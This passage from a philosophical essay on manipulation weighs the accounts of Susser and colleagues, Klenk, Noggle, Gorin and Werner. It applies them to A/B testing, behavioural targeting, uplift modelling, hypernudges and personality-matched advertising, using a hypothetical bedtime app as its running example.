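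The premise that losing authorship is bad in itself is more plausible. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. Most people feel this way about some of their choices. But a decorator would choose for Scanlon, whereas the friends left the choice to the drinker.

The quiet app is a better example for Susser and colleagues' argument than the articles are. Its user could not give the timing that influenced her as a reason for what she did, whereas the drinker could cite the calories.

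### Manipulation in plain sight

Other philosophers disagree about the friends who tempted the drinker. Noggle lists tempting as a form of manipulation, along with lying and playing on emotions. *Manipulation and Influence*, a doctoral thesis that develops his view, explains that a tempter inflames a desire the person has good reason not to act on. Susser and colleagues discuss a nastier case from Moti Gorin, in which an employee openly tries to make a recovering alcoholic colleague relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion. They deny that this is manipulation, for the same reason they gave about the martinis.

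Guilt trips and nagging raise the same difficulty. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk (2022) borrows a case in which a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. She may know exactly what he is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who openly nags for a new phone.

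Susser and colleagues suspect that most such people have tried to hide what they are doing and failed, and that we call them manipulative because they often try. This may be true of some guilt trips, but it can't be true of the teenager. Where people don't try to hide the pressure, Susser and colleagues must say, as they did about the martinis, that it either coerces people or moves them by bad reasons.

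Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, gives several arguments against calling open manipulation coercion. If it were coercion, an adulterer could escape all blame by showing that someone had openly seduced him. Cohen also describes drug companies that send attractive sales representatives to doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are attentive, and the attention works anyway, but it would be absurd to call this coercion. Susser and colleagues could agree, since they speak of coercion only when a person can't resist. They could say instead that the doctors acted for bad reasons. But a company that relies on charm hopes the doctors will deliberate badly, which doesn't fit Susser and colleagues' description of persuasion as an open appeal to a person's ability to deliberate.

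This dispute is partly about the word "manipulation", and Susser and colleagues could let their critics use it for open pressure as well. But some of the same examples count against their claim that people can weigh an influence once they know about it. Klenk imagines Zaire, an online marketing expert who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and does her best to ignore it, yet she begins to have doubts. Cohen cites research on open-label placebos, which suggests that the pills can work even when the doctor has told the patient what they are.

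Still, knowing helps Zaire somewhat. She can block the advertisements, and she can ask whether her doubts come from them, which might never occur to someone who thought the advertisements were a coincidence. Knowing about an influence improves a person's chance of resisting it, but we can learn by how much only from experiments that compare covert with open persuasion.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, influence that the target notices is not manipulation. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by getting a buyer to imagine his colleagues' envy. If the buyer realizes what the salesman is doing, then on this view the salesman has not manipulated him, though he did what he would have done to a less alert customer. The objection is less serious than it sounds, because Susser and colleagues can still condemn the salesman's practice as manipulative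 even when it fails.

### Hidden influence or hidden intention?

Some philosophers think manipulators hide their intentions rather than their influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield argues that they use methods that make their intentions obscure and deniable. This view fits the story about the articles better than the idea of hidden influence does, because the drinker saw the articles and missed only their purpose.

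It does not fit the nagging teenager, whose intention is obvious. Belohrad replies that we should ask whether manipulators could be truly explicit about their intentions, not whether a victim happens to see through them. Cohen answers that a doctor who prescribes an open-label placebo is completely explicit, and it works. (One could doubt whether such an honest doctor is manipulating anyone.)

The two views differ on the quiet app. The company hides its method but not its aim, since everybody knows it wants users to go to bed. If manipulation requires a hidden intention, the app does not seem to manipulate anybody. On that view, Susser and colleagues would also have to change their verdict on Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that claimed to fit its messages to individual voters' personalities. A voter could see that an advertisement was meant to win her vote, but she was unlikely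 to know that the firm had tailored it to her. Belohrad could say that the firm hid a further intention, to play on her particular fears. But if every secret method involves a hidden intention, the two views differ little.

Whether hiding a method is also deceit can depend on who hides it. Cohen quotes Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deceptive if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. Patients expect a clinic to explain their treatment, so a sleep clinic that gave them the quiet app without explaining its method could be deceiving them, even if an ordinary company that did the same would not be.

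### Does manipulation always reduce autonomy?

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, question whether manipulation has to reduce autonomy. They read Susser and colleagues as saying that it does so by definition. They think we have to check whether it does, just as we have to check whether a bottle is plastic, even though many are.

One hypothetical example is an app called Breakthrough. Its creator, Johannes, values autonomy above everything and wants to free people from convention. The app reminds users of their goals and points out how social expectations may have shaped those goals. It also prompts users to reflect on their motives and perhaps revise them, guided partly by what its algorithm classifies as good reasons. Cordula, a keen user, eventually "breaks through". She stops seeing several old friends because the friendships seem merely conventional. She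 also prepares for a triathlon, and she prefers her new life.

Klenk and Hancock argue that Cordula is autonomous by two leading accounts. She can evaluate and adjust her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and she responds to reasons for and against what she does. Yet they have "a nagging sense" that she has given up too much of her life to the app, and its influence seems overpowering and illegitimate to them. They conclude that the app manipulates her without undermining her autonomy.

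The example doesn't show this, because nothing in it is hidden. Cordula knows that the app makes her question her goals, which is why she uses it. Susser and colleagues can agree that she is autonomous and deny that anyone has manipulated her. The unease could easily come from something else, such as the lost friendships. If the same app had brought Cordula closer to her friends, few readers would feel uneasy, though its method would be the same. If a blunt friend had asked her the same questions, we would probably say that he greatly influenced her, not that he manipulated her.

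Now suppose the algorithm favours athletic goals, so it reminds Cordula of the triathlon every day but hardly ever of her friends, and Johannes conceals this. Then he does seem to be manipulating her. But it is no longer clear that she is autonomous, because she compared her old and new lives without being reminded of what was good about the old one.

Klenk and Hancock also have an argument that does not depend on Cordula. Whenever someone endorses her reasons, we can ask how she came to endorse them, whether those grounds are her own, and so on without end. Manipulation could enter at any step, so if autonomy required every step to be free of it, hardly anyone would be autonomous. This argument is more convincing than the example, and it shows that people can act autonomously even if somebody once manipulated them, but it does not show that a hidden influence on tonight's decision leaves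 that decision autonomous.

One way to stop the regress is to ask only whether the person would approve of this influence if she learned about it. By that test, the quiet app's timing reduces a user's autonomy if she would be angry to learn about it, but not if she wouldn't mind. Hidden influence would then often reduce autonomy, but not by definition, which is roughly what Klenk and Hancock wanted to show.

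The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a more persuasive example than Breakthrough. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner, but when she is tempted to go back, Irving manipulates her into staying away. It would have been better if he had found another way, but the encyclopedia suggests that he may undermine her autonomy briefly while increasing it overall. The same could be true of the quiet app, which may weaken its user's control over a single evening while helping her keep her resolution to sleep more.

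Klenk and Hancock want researchers to study the experiences that lead people to feel that a technology has compromised their autonomy. This would be useful, but it could entirely miss an app that influences people without their noticing. They would have no experience of the influence to report unless researchers first told them about it.

### What disclosure would and would not cure

If the influence is wrong because it is secret, companies should be able to fix the problem by telling people. By the practical test, the open app's settings page is enough even for a user who never reads it, because she could easily find out about the timing. In their longer article, Susser and colleagues also describe manipulation as influencing people without their conscious awareness. Their answer about cigarette warnings suggests that they don't mean this literally. If they did, the open app would be manipulating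 everyone who hasn't read the page.

Susser and colleagues do not think a standard privacy notice is enough to neutralise manipulation, because a person has to understand who is trying to influence her, how and why. A short notice leaves much of this out, and a long one overwhelms her. People also stop noticing the technology they use every day, much as they stop noticing their glasses. A user who read the settings page in March may not remember it when a prompt appears in June.

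The company could instead put a line on the prompt, such as "Sent now because you usually stop at this point." The user would then learn about the method when she could act on it. If the company showed this line to a random half of its users, it could also find out whether the secrecy had mattered. If both groups went to bed equally early, the company would have had little to gain from hiding the method. If the line made the prompts less effective, some of their effect may have depended on users' ignorance, although the extra text might also have annoyed people.

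Klenk worries that if manipulation stops when people notice it, governments may find it easier to educate the public than to restrict companies, and people who fail to protect themselves may get the blame. The danger is real, but Susser and colleagues say that individuals cannot be left to defend themselves, and they also want limits on the collection of personal data.

Some objections would remain after full disclosure. Susser and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who shows advertisements to people he suspects are depressed, and only at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. They would condemn this as manipulative. Suppose he added the caption "You are seeing this now because you are probably at your lowest." On their account, the influence would no longer be manipulative because it would no longer be hidden, but many people would find it just as objectionable. They would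 object that he chose the moment because people would be easier to influence then. Klenk's own theory is closer to this complaint, since it faults people who don't care whether their methods reveal any reasons to those they influence.

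## Influence selected for its effect, not its reasons

Suppose the makers of the bedtime app want better wording for the evening prompt. One writer suggests "Your alarm is set for 6:15," and another suggests "Don't break your 12-night streak." Both messages are accurate. For a month the app shows each user one of the two at random. The streak message gets 36% of users to put the phone down within ten minutes, and the alarm message gets 31%, so the company sends everyone the streak message.

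Software companies call this an A/B test, and they choose headlines, colours and layouts this way too. Nobody in this example lied, and the company could publish the whole procedure on its settings page. But no one considered whether either message helped a user see a reason to go to bed. The alarm message probably did, since a person who has to get up at 6:15 has a reason to stop watching. The company kept the streak message because it worked, although a streak is a weaker reason, if it is one at all.

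### Klenk's indifference view

For Klenk (2024), that is enough to make the message manipulative. *Rethinking Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence that aims at a particular goal through means that were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. Someone who persuades you wants you to change your mind because you see why you should, while a manipulator uses whatever brings the change about.

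In Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, an influence reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what her reasons support because she recognises those reasons. Arguments can do this, but so can a picture, a hint or a show of emotion. For example, a friend who cries while describing a car crash may be revealing a reason to wear a seat belt.

Influence can be manipulative even when the person has a good reason to do what the influencer wants. The bedtime app's users, for example, have excellent reasons to sleep. Parents often know that a small child has a reason to put on a coat, but they say whatever will get the child to put it on. *(Online) Manipulation* counts this as manipulation, though Klenk suspects that it is often permissible.

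Klenk used to call such influence "careless", but he dropped the word because it made people think of someone lazy, whereas the typical manipulator plans every detail. A company that runs a thousand A/B tests is very careful in the ordinary sense, but it is indifferent to whether its messages show people reasons.

To find out whether an influence is manipulative, Klenk suggests asking whether the influencer would have chosen it even if it had revealed no reasons. His example is the push messages in Headspace, a meditation app. If the designers would have sent them anyway, because they keep people using the app, the messages are manipulative. (The paper says that the answer "no" would make them manipulative, but this must be a slip, since it contradicts the definition.)

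The streak message clearly fails this test. The alarm message would also have failed if it had won, because the company would have kept it for its 36%, not for what it told people. So on Klenk's view, a true message that shows people a good reason can still be manipulative.

Good engineering is therefore no defence, because engineers can turn an honest system into a manipulative one by improving it. The writer of the alarm message may have chosen it because people forget how early they have to get up. But once the company tests the wording, then the timing, then the sound, it chooses more and more of what users experience purely for effect. In that sense a skilful team can make the app more manipulative than a clumsy one would, although Klenk treats manipulation as all-or-nothing, so strictly speaking a company that tests a thousand messages is no more manipulative than one that tests two.

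The company could satisfy Klenk and still test its messages. An editor could first select only messages that remind users of a reason they gave when they signed up. The company could then test these and use the most effective one, which would reveal a reason to users.

### Gorin's politicians

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that a message can be manipulative even when it gives people a good reason. He rejects the common view that manipulation must bypass or subvert a person's ability to reason.

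In his Election case, a presidential candidate named Jones, who is very sceptical about the existence of God, quotes Scripture at his rallies because he needs the votes of religious conservatives. His listeners infer that he is like them, which, given their values, seems a reason to vote for him. Jones has manipulated them without bypassing their reasoning, since his plan would fail if they couldn't draw the inference.

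Election shows that a manipulator can work through people's reasoning, but Jones is also insincere, and his voters would probably choose differently if they knew more. Gorin therefore adds a case in which the reasons are good. Candidate Green cares only about global warming and knows she would lose if she said so. She uses pollsters to find the most popular position on every other issue, then adopts those positions and argues for them persuasively. We can even suppose that the positions are right. She wins, then pushes through climate policies that most of her voters oppose. In another case, someone gives you sound advice for two months so that you will later believe an outrageous lie, but has to leave the country before telling it.

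Gorin quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, who says a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Mills concludes that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin replies that a good reason can be just as effective a lever, so people who care only about the effect will use good reasons whenever those work best.

That seems right, but his examples don't show that indifference to reasons is what makes the influence manipulative. Green hides what she cares about most, and the adviser hides a planned lie. Compare a barrister who chooses sound arguments because she expects them to sway the jury. The jurors know that she would be arguing the opposite if the other side had hired her. Few people would say that she manipulates them, although she may be just as indifferent as Green. Much of our reaction to Green is probably a reaction to her secrecy. (The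 barrister's case isn't a perfect match for an app, because jurors also hear from the other side.)

### Noggle's Mistake Account

In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) defends a rival theory, the Mistake Account, according to which all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, attention to something that hardly matters, or a desire that doesn't match what the person thinks she has reason to do.

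The theory is meant to explain why we use the word "manipulation" for both tricks and pressure such as nagging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle argues that people who give in to manipulative pressure choose akratically, meaning against their own better judgement, and that this is also a mistake. Cohen has questioned whether pressure works this way. A parent who buys the phone to stop the nagging may have sensibly decided that peace is worth the money.

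On Noggle's account, the alarm message is not manipulative, however the company chose it. The streak message is harder to classify. A user who enjoys keeping up her streak makes no mistake, but she gives a number far more weight than it deserves if she leaves her sister's birthday party at nine to protect it. The Uber driver who was $10 short of $330 may have made the same mistake. If the round figure drew his attention away from how tired he was, Noggle could call the message manipulative.

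When the quiet app's prompt arrives between episodes, the user needn't believe anything false. She herself thinks it best to go to bed, so staying up would have been the akratic choice. Unless the app's timing distorts her judgement in some other way, the Mistake Account does not count that timing as manipulative.

The two theories require different evidence. We could apply Klenk's before anybody received a message, by looking at how the company chooses its messages. To apply Noggle's, we would have to find out how a message works on the people who receive it. We can't learn this from click rates, because a message that reminds people of something important and a message that confuses them may both have a click rate of 36%.

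For the same reason, someone who accepts Noggle's theory can still worry about A/B testing. If confusion raises the score, a test that measures only the score will select confusing messages. Indifference to reasons would then be a cause of manipulation, though not itself manipulation.

### Whose standards count?

People disagree about what counts as a mistake, so the Mistake Account needs a standard. Noggle's 1996 article used the influencer's own standard: manipulating someone means moving her beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the influencer considers ideal for her. Werner (2024) argues in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that this standard gives the wrong results.

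He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student because he thinks it ideal for her to be afraid and to know her place. By the 1996 standard, the principal isn't manipulating her, because he is moving her towards the state he sincerely thinks she should be in. Werner's more extreme example is Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in ideal condition when they serve his interests. Nothing Egon does for his own benefit could count as manipulation. But when he occasionally gives in to an impulse to be kind, he thinks he is leading people astray, so his kindness would count as manipulation.

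The problem could also arise at a company, not just with imaginary egoists. If a company's executives sincerely believed that everyone was better off spending more time on their service, by this standard they could not manipulate anyone into doing so.

Werner says that the Mistake Account seems neutral about whose perspective decides what is a mistake, although Noggle presents it as an extension of his earlier view. An objective standard would handle the case of Egon. But reasonable people often disagree about whether a remark calls for anger or only annoyance, and there may be no objective answer. An objective standard also implies that you could manipulate a friend by moving her towards an attitude that you both believe, after careful thought, is right.

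Klenk's theory is also about the influencer, but it has less trouble with Egon, who uses whatever works. Werner credits the theory with transparency because it supplies a rule for how people should treat each other. The principal is a harder case, since he might believe that his tone reveals a real reason for fear. *Interpersonal Manipulation* would count him as manipulative because it also requires influencers to use methods that actually reveal reasons. But this requirement would also count a friend as manipulative for sincerely offering you a bad argument, when most of us would just call her mistaken.

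### Can software without intentions manipulate?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program that tries out different content, notifications and layouts, and keeps the ones that increase some target behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. The program could easily end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. A programmer might object that manipulation requires an intention, and a program that compares two percentages has none.

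One can accept the objection and say that such a program never manipulates anyone, or say instead that manipulation requires no state of mind. According to the encyclopedia, many people will probably dislike both answers. Some philosophers take a middle position and say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense or have "manipulation-like" effects.

We can answer the objection for the bedtime app by looking at the designers, who set the target and wrote the rule that keeps the winning message. They may never have intended to make anyone anxious about a streak, but the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that such a specific intention is unnecessary. In her view, it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want and be reckless about how you do it. A company that automates its choice of messages and never reads the winning ones fits this description well.

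This answer is less convincing when a system behaves in ways that its designers did not intend or foresee. *The Ethics of Generative AI* raises this problem for chatbots, which sometimes mislead people although nobody designed them to. Even when we know what a system's makers intended, their intention may be only weakly connected to how it influences users. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said that its makers knew they were setting out to "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology". Klenk doubts that we can infer much from Parker's intention about how the site influenced any particular user years later.

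Klenk therefore replaces intentions with functions. He argues that an influence is not accidental if its function explains why it is there. A hard-to-find cancel button functions to keep subscribers, whether or not any designer meant it to. In another of his posts, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he says that YouTube's recommender system only metaphorically "wants" people to stay on the site, but that the metaphor is based on what the system optimises. It recommends a video because the video is likely to keep someone watching, whether or not she has any reason to watch it.

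Suppose a bug in the bedtime app delays every prompt by seven minutes, and more people go to bed. At first the delay is an accident. If the testing software then keeps the delay because more people respond, its effect explains why it is still there, even if no employee knows about it. This seems a good enough reason to treat the delay differently from an accident, but it doesn't make the software blameworthy. If anyone is to blame, it is the people at the company, who could find out what their software has kept and change what it selects for.

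In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk also suggested that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most machines could not understand causes, let alone reasons. This now looks dated, since language models can explain the reasons for a decision quite well. In any case, if a system's function can replace intention when we accuse the system of manipulation, it should also do so when we defend the system. The company could program its software to favour messages after which users can name a reason of their own for going to bed. Revealing reasons would then be part of the system's function, even if the software understood none of them.

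### Road markings, shop music and a true advertisement

Klenk accepts that his definition is broad and covers very many ordinary sales. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he says that avoiding classifying AI systems as manipulative too broadly remains a key challenge. Some everyday examples suggest that the same difficulty arises outside AI.

If engineers paint stripes across a road closer and closer together before a sharp bend, drivers feel as if they are speeding up, so they brake. The engineers chose the spacing because it slows cars down, and they would have chosen it even if it revealed no reason to slow down. They are therefore manipulating drivers by Klenk's test. Klenk could reply that the feeling of speed does reveal a reason, since many drivers really are going too fast for the bend. But the stripes would have the same effect on a driver who had already slowed down enough. Noggle's theory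 has a similar problem, because a false impression of acceleration is a mistake. Both theories seem to count the stripes as manipulation, though most drivers would presumably be glad of them.

A clothes shop plays slow music so that customers will stay longer and buy more. A slow song is no reason to buy a second sweater, so this also counts as manipulation under Klenk's test. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on whether the music leads people to misjudge what they want. But the shop may also keep the heating on in January for the same purpose, and it would be strange to call that manipulative. Warmth gives people a reason to stay, and they know it. Pleasant music does too, up to a point. Klenk's definition is about revealing reasons, and it is not obvious how to apply it to influences that create them.

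The most difficult example for Klenk is a true advertisement. A bootmaker tests twenty accurate headlines, and the one that gets the most clicks is "Free resoling for ten years." A rival with the same policy uses the same headline because he thinks buyers ought to know about it. Klenk says that a marketer who puts up a poster about a medicine's real benefits isn't manipulating anyone, even if he doesn't care about the people who read it. On Klenk's view, then, the rival isn't manipulating his customers, but the bootmaker is, with the same words, because he would have run any headline that won. Yet the bootmaker's customers learn something true and relevant and can buy the boots for that reason, so it is hard to see what they have lost.

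Klenk can reply that "manipulative" does not mean "wrong". Aylsworth also thinks that calling persuasive advertising manipulative is not enough to condemn it, because the customer may accept the process that shaped her desires. This reply preserves the definition, but if road markings and honest advertisements can be manipulative, then showing that an app is manipulative does not show that it wrongs anybody.

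We also need an account of when people are entitled to an influence that reveals reasons. Klenk says that manipulation is wrong where the norms of the situation call for persuasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Greenspan similarly thinks that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship. Suppose a doctor recommends whichever treatment patients accept most readily. Even if this happens to be the best treatment, her patients have a complaint, because they came to her for a judgement about what they had reason to do, which nobody expects from a bootmaker's headline.

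The bedtime app's prompts seem closer to the headline than to the doctor, since users signed up for help getting to bed and already knew why they wanted it. But if the company added a chatbot to answer questions about insomnia and selected its answers by how many people renewed their subscriptions, the chatbot's users would have the same complaint as the doctor's patients, even when the answers were correct.

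## Behavioural targeting: prediction, tailoring and measured effects

Behavioural targeting means using records of a person's past behaviour to choose what to show them or how to put it. The makers of the bedtime app tested two messages and sent everyone the streak message, which did better on average. But it may have done little for parents of small children, who perhaps care more about a 6:15 alarm than about a streak. If the company can guess from its records which users are these parents, it can send them the alarm message and everyone else the streak message.

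### From records to a prompt

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, divides behavioural targeting into five phases: firms collect data about people, store it, analyse it, pass it on to other firms and use it to choose advertisements. In his example, a firm may profile someone who often visits websites about cars and football as a male sports enthusiast. When he books a flight to Amsterdam, the firm may show him advertisements for tickets to an Ajax match.

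The quiet bedtime app does most of this inside one company. For every prompt, it records the time, what the user was doing on her phone, and whether she put it down within ten minutes. The company trains a model on a few million of these records. The model is software that finds patterns in them and uses those patterns to predict how someone will respond. Perhaps users put the phone down after 30% of prompts overall, but after 48% when an episode has just ended and they got up before seven. At 10:50 one evening, a subscriber who got up at 6:15 finishes an episode. The model predicts that she is relatively likely to put the phone down, so the app sends the prompt. The company then adds her response to the records it uses to retrain the model.

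Benn and Lazar distinguish the data used to train a model from the data a company uses to target someone. With a model trained on other people's data, a company can infer something that the target never told anyone. In their example, a company learns from other people's records that certain music, podcasts and browsing habits are associated with a certain sexuality. It can then infer the sexuality of a user who has revealed only those habits. She can't prevent this by keeping her sexuality private, because the company learned the association from other people. The bedtime app might similarly infer from a person's nighttime activity that she has a new baby or has started drinking.

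If an app always sends its prompt at the minute predicted to work best, the company can't learn from the feedback what would have happened at a different minute or with no prompt. To find out, it has to send some prompts at random times and, on some evenings, send none.

### Choosing people by how far they can be moved

Suppose the company wants to sell an annual plan and can send the offer to only one of two users. The first has a 60% chance of buying the plan without the offer and a 62% chance with it. The second has a 5% chance without the offer and a 15% chance with it.

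The uplift of a message is the difference it makes to the chance that someone acts:

uplift = (chance of acting with the message) − (chance of acting without it)

The uplift is 2 percentage points for the first user and 10 for the second. If the company sent the offer to a thousand people like the first user, it would make 620 sales, but 600 of those people would have bought the plan anyway. A thousand people like the second user would buy only 150 plans, 100 of them because of the offer. A system built to maximise extra sales therefore targets the second user, although she is much less likely to buy.

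Nobody can observe one person's uplift, because on a given evening she either gets the message or doesn't. The company has to estimate it by randomly withholding the message from some people who resemble her and comparing them with those who get it. Her 10 points are therefore an average for people like her. The offer might tempt all of them slightly, or it might change the minds of one in ten and not affect the rest.

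Benn and Lazar name four groups that a targeter tries to tell apart. "Sure things" will act even without the message, and "lost causes" won't act even with it. "Persuadables" have high uplift, while "do not disturbs" have negative uplift because the message makes them less likely to act.

Ranking people by uplift means ranking them by how easily someone else can change what they do. This need not be disrespectful, though it can sound that way. Benn and Lazar think manipulation is wrong partly because the manipulator treats another person as a subordinate whose will is there to be taken over. But a clinic whose staff have time for a hundred phone calls a day might call patients who tend to forget their appointments and skip those who always come or never do. The staff would be choosing people by uplift, and it would be odd for a patient to feel insulted.

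The clinic's staff know that their calls work because people forget things, but the seller of the annual plan may not know why its offer works. The second user might have a 10-point uplift because she hadn't heard of the plan and it would save her money, or because she finds it hard to refuse anything late at night, like the teenagers whom Facebook could reportedly identify at their unhappiest. The uplift doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In the experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, less educated people were more susceptible to a mild dark pattern. A company that ranked people by uplift would have aimed that design mostly at them, without recording anyone's education.

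So selection by uplift seems disrespectful when a company neither knows nor cares what makes its targets easy to influence. It also perversely leaves alone people who react angrily to messages, the "do not disturbs", while people who give in quietly are sent more and more. This matters less for the bedtime app, because its users, unlike a seller's targets, asked for help with evenings when they would otherwise stay up.

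### The product, the pitch and the concealment test

Benn and Lazar distinguish targeting the product from tailoring the message. A bookshop that shows a cycling guide to people who read about cycling is targeting the product. It is tailoring the message if it tells one customer that the guide is a best seller and another that only one copy is left, because it has worked out that the first follows crowds and the second fears missing out. Some psychologists think that each person is consistently more susceptible to some tactics than to others, so a company could keep a "persuasion profile" of each customer. Benn and Lazar say there is little public information about how many companies do this. A/B testing a message on different groups is common and can have much the same result without individual profiles.

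Product targeting is older than the internet. For example, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* that motorcycle magazines carry few advertisements for cosmetics. They think tailoring is worse because presenting the same product or candidate differently to different people comes close to manipulation, especially when the message plays on a person's anxieties.

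Benn and Lazar are less sure that tailoring is distinctive, since ordinary advertising also plays on people's biases. They argue that influence can be morally problematic, whether or not we call it manipulation, when it hides a fact that might make it less effective if known. We can test for this by asking whether the influence would weaken if the person knew how somebody had chosen it. The customer who hears that only one copy is left might well resist if she learned what the shop was telling everyone else.

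Product targeting can also fail this test. A person might happily click on an advertisement for running shoes until she reads that she is seeing it "because your frequent use of smart scales implies that you are dieting". Most companies give a vaguer explanation, such as her browsing history. Still, Benn and Lazar think that most online behavioural advertising targets products by familiar methods of dividing up a market, and they are more suspicious of tailoring.

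Susser and colleagues' account of hidden influence depends on whether a person could easily become aware of the influence, while the concealment test depends on what effect her awareness would have. A secret method that nobody would mind therefore passes the test, though it fails their condition.

The test's result depends on who is doing the influencing. Benn and Lazar cite research in which personalisation by trusted brands worked better when the brands were open about it, and other research in which openness provoked resistance to brands that people didn't already trust. The same targeting could therefore pass the test at a company people trust and fail at one they don't. People can also resist for reasons that have little to do with being wronged. A user of the quiet app who learned about its timing might stay up out of pride and regret it in the morning. Failing the test is a good reason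 to look more closely at an influence, but it doesn't prove that the influence is wrong.

The quiet app picks the minute based on how susceptible it infers the user to be. This makes its timing much more like a tailored message than like an advertisement for the right book, even though the app changes neither the product nor the wording.

### Hypernudges

A nudge steers choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any or much altering incentives. A cafeteria that puts its salad at eye level nudges every customer in the same way. The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for a choice setting that adapts to each user. *Measuring Automated Influence* (Susser and Grimaldi, 2021) quotes her description of such nudges as "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent".

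A cafeteria that used behavioural targeting would rearrange its shelves for each customer. It would put the salad where she usually looks first and, if she took the chips anyway, try a different arrangement the next day. No real cafeteria could do this, but software can rearrange a screen with almost no effort.

Each arrangement, taken alone, is an ordinary nudge, but two things change when the arrangements adapt. First, a customer who notices the salad trick can defeat it by learning to look past it, whereas a user who learns to ignore the 10:50 prompt may start receiving it at 10:40. Second, customers of an ordinary cafeteria all see the same shelf, so they can discuss it and complain together. Users of an adaptive service each see a different screen, and a journalist who opens a new account to investigate will see one that has not yet adapted to anybody.

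Adapting to each user can also be considerate. A bedtime app that sent everyone a prompt at ten o'clock would pester nurses on the night shift and people already asleep. Whether hypernudges deserve more suspicion than plain nudges depends partly on whether they are "highly potent", which is an empirical question.

### Personality-matched advertisements in 2017

The best-known evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reports three advertising campaigns on Facebook. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, but it did let them target people by the pages they liked. In a database of users who had taken a personality questionnaire, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted, so the researchers aimed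 their ads at people who liked those pages.

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women, showing extraverts and introverts both advertisements written for extraverts and advertisements written for introverts. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their inferred personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as those who saw a mismatched one. The second campaign used the same design for a crossword app but matched advertisements to openness, a trait that covers curiosity and a taste for novelty. The third promoted a puzzle game to people who liked similar games and were, on average, introverted. It compared the company's usual text, which promised intense action, with a gentler one: "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

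The ratios sound impressive, but the absolute numbers were small. They work out as follows.

| Campaign by Matz and colleagues | Comparison | Purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached | Extra per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Matched v mismatched | 15 v 10 | 5 |
| Crossword app | Matched v mismatched | 661 v 507 | 154 |
| Puzzle game | Tailored v standard text | 374 v 324 | 50 |

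The beauty campaign reached more than 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Matching made a difference of about five purchases for every 100,000 women.

Susser and Grimaldi describe the matched advertisements as nearly 50% more effective than generic ones, but the beauty campaign had no generic version. It compared advertisements that suited their audience with advertisements that suited the opposite kind of person. The gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the mismatched advertisements may have put people off. Only the puzzle game campaign included a standard advertisement, which the tailored one outperformed by about 15%. The tailored text may simply have been better, although the researchers report further analysis suggesting that this was not the whole explanation.

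A more serious criticism concerns how Facebook delivers advertisements. American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) reports research showing that A/B tests on advertising platforms do not support the causal conclusions that a randomised experiment would. BBC Science Focus' *Facebook is still experimenting on you in really strange ways, research claims* explains that the platforms' algorithms show each advertisement to the people they predict will engage with it most, instead of assigning versions at random. Each version therefore reaches different kinds of people, which may explain a difference in sales that would otherwise be attributed to the wording.

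This could have affected the 2017 campaigns. Among people low in openness, the matching crossword advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatching one only 8,926. Random assignment with equal odds would not produce that split, though a difference in budgets might. This group also produced most of the campaign's effect, since matching made no significant difference among people high in openness.

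Matz and colleagues argue that their estimates are conservative because they judged each person's personality from a single liked page. That may be true, but more data cannot make up for the lack of random assignment.

### Messages personalised by language models

A language model can now write a different advertisement for every reader at almost no cost, so researchers have returned to the question with better controls and found mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals that were generic, written for the recipient's demographic group or written for the wrong group. Appeals written for the right group raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. The last result supports the suspicion about the beauty campaign, because comparing matched messages with mismatched ones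 overstates the effect of personalisation.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by language models with those written by human experts. In the first study, which had 400 participants and used advertisements fitted to personality traits, people chose the model's version 51.1% of the time, a virtual tie. The second study, with 800 participants, replaced the personal fitting with general techniques such as appeals to authority, and people preferred the model's advertisements 59.1% of the time. Neither study measured what personalisation adds, but the model's advantage was clearest when the advertisements were not personalised.

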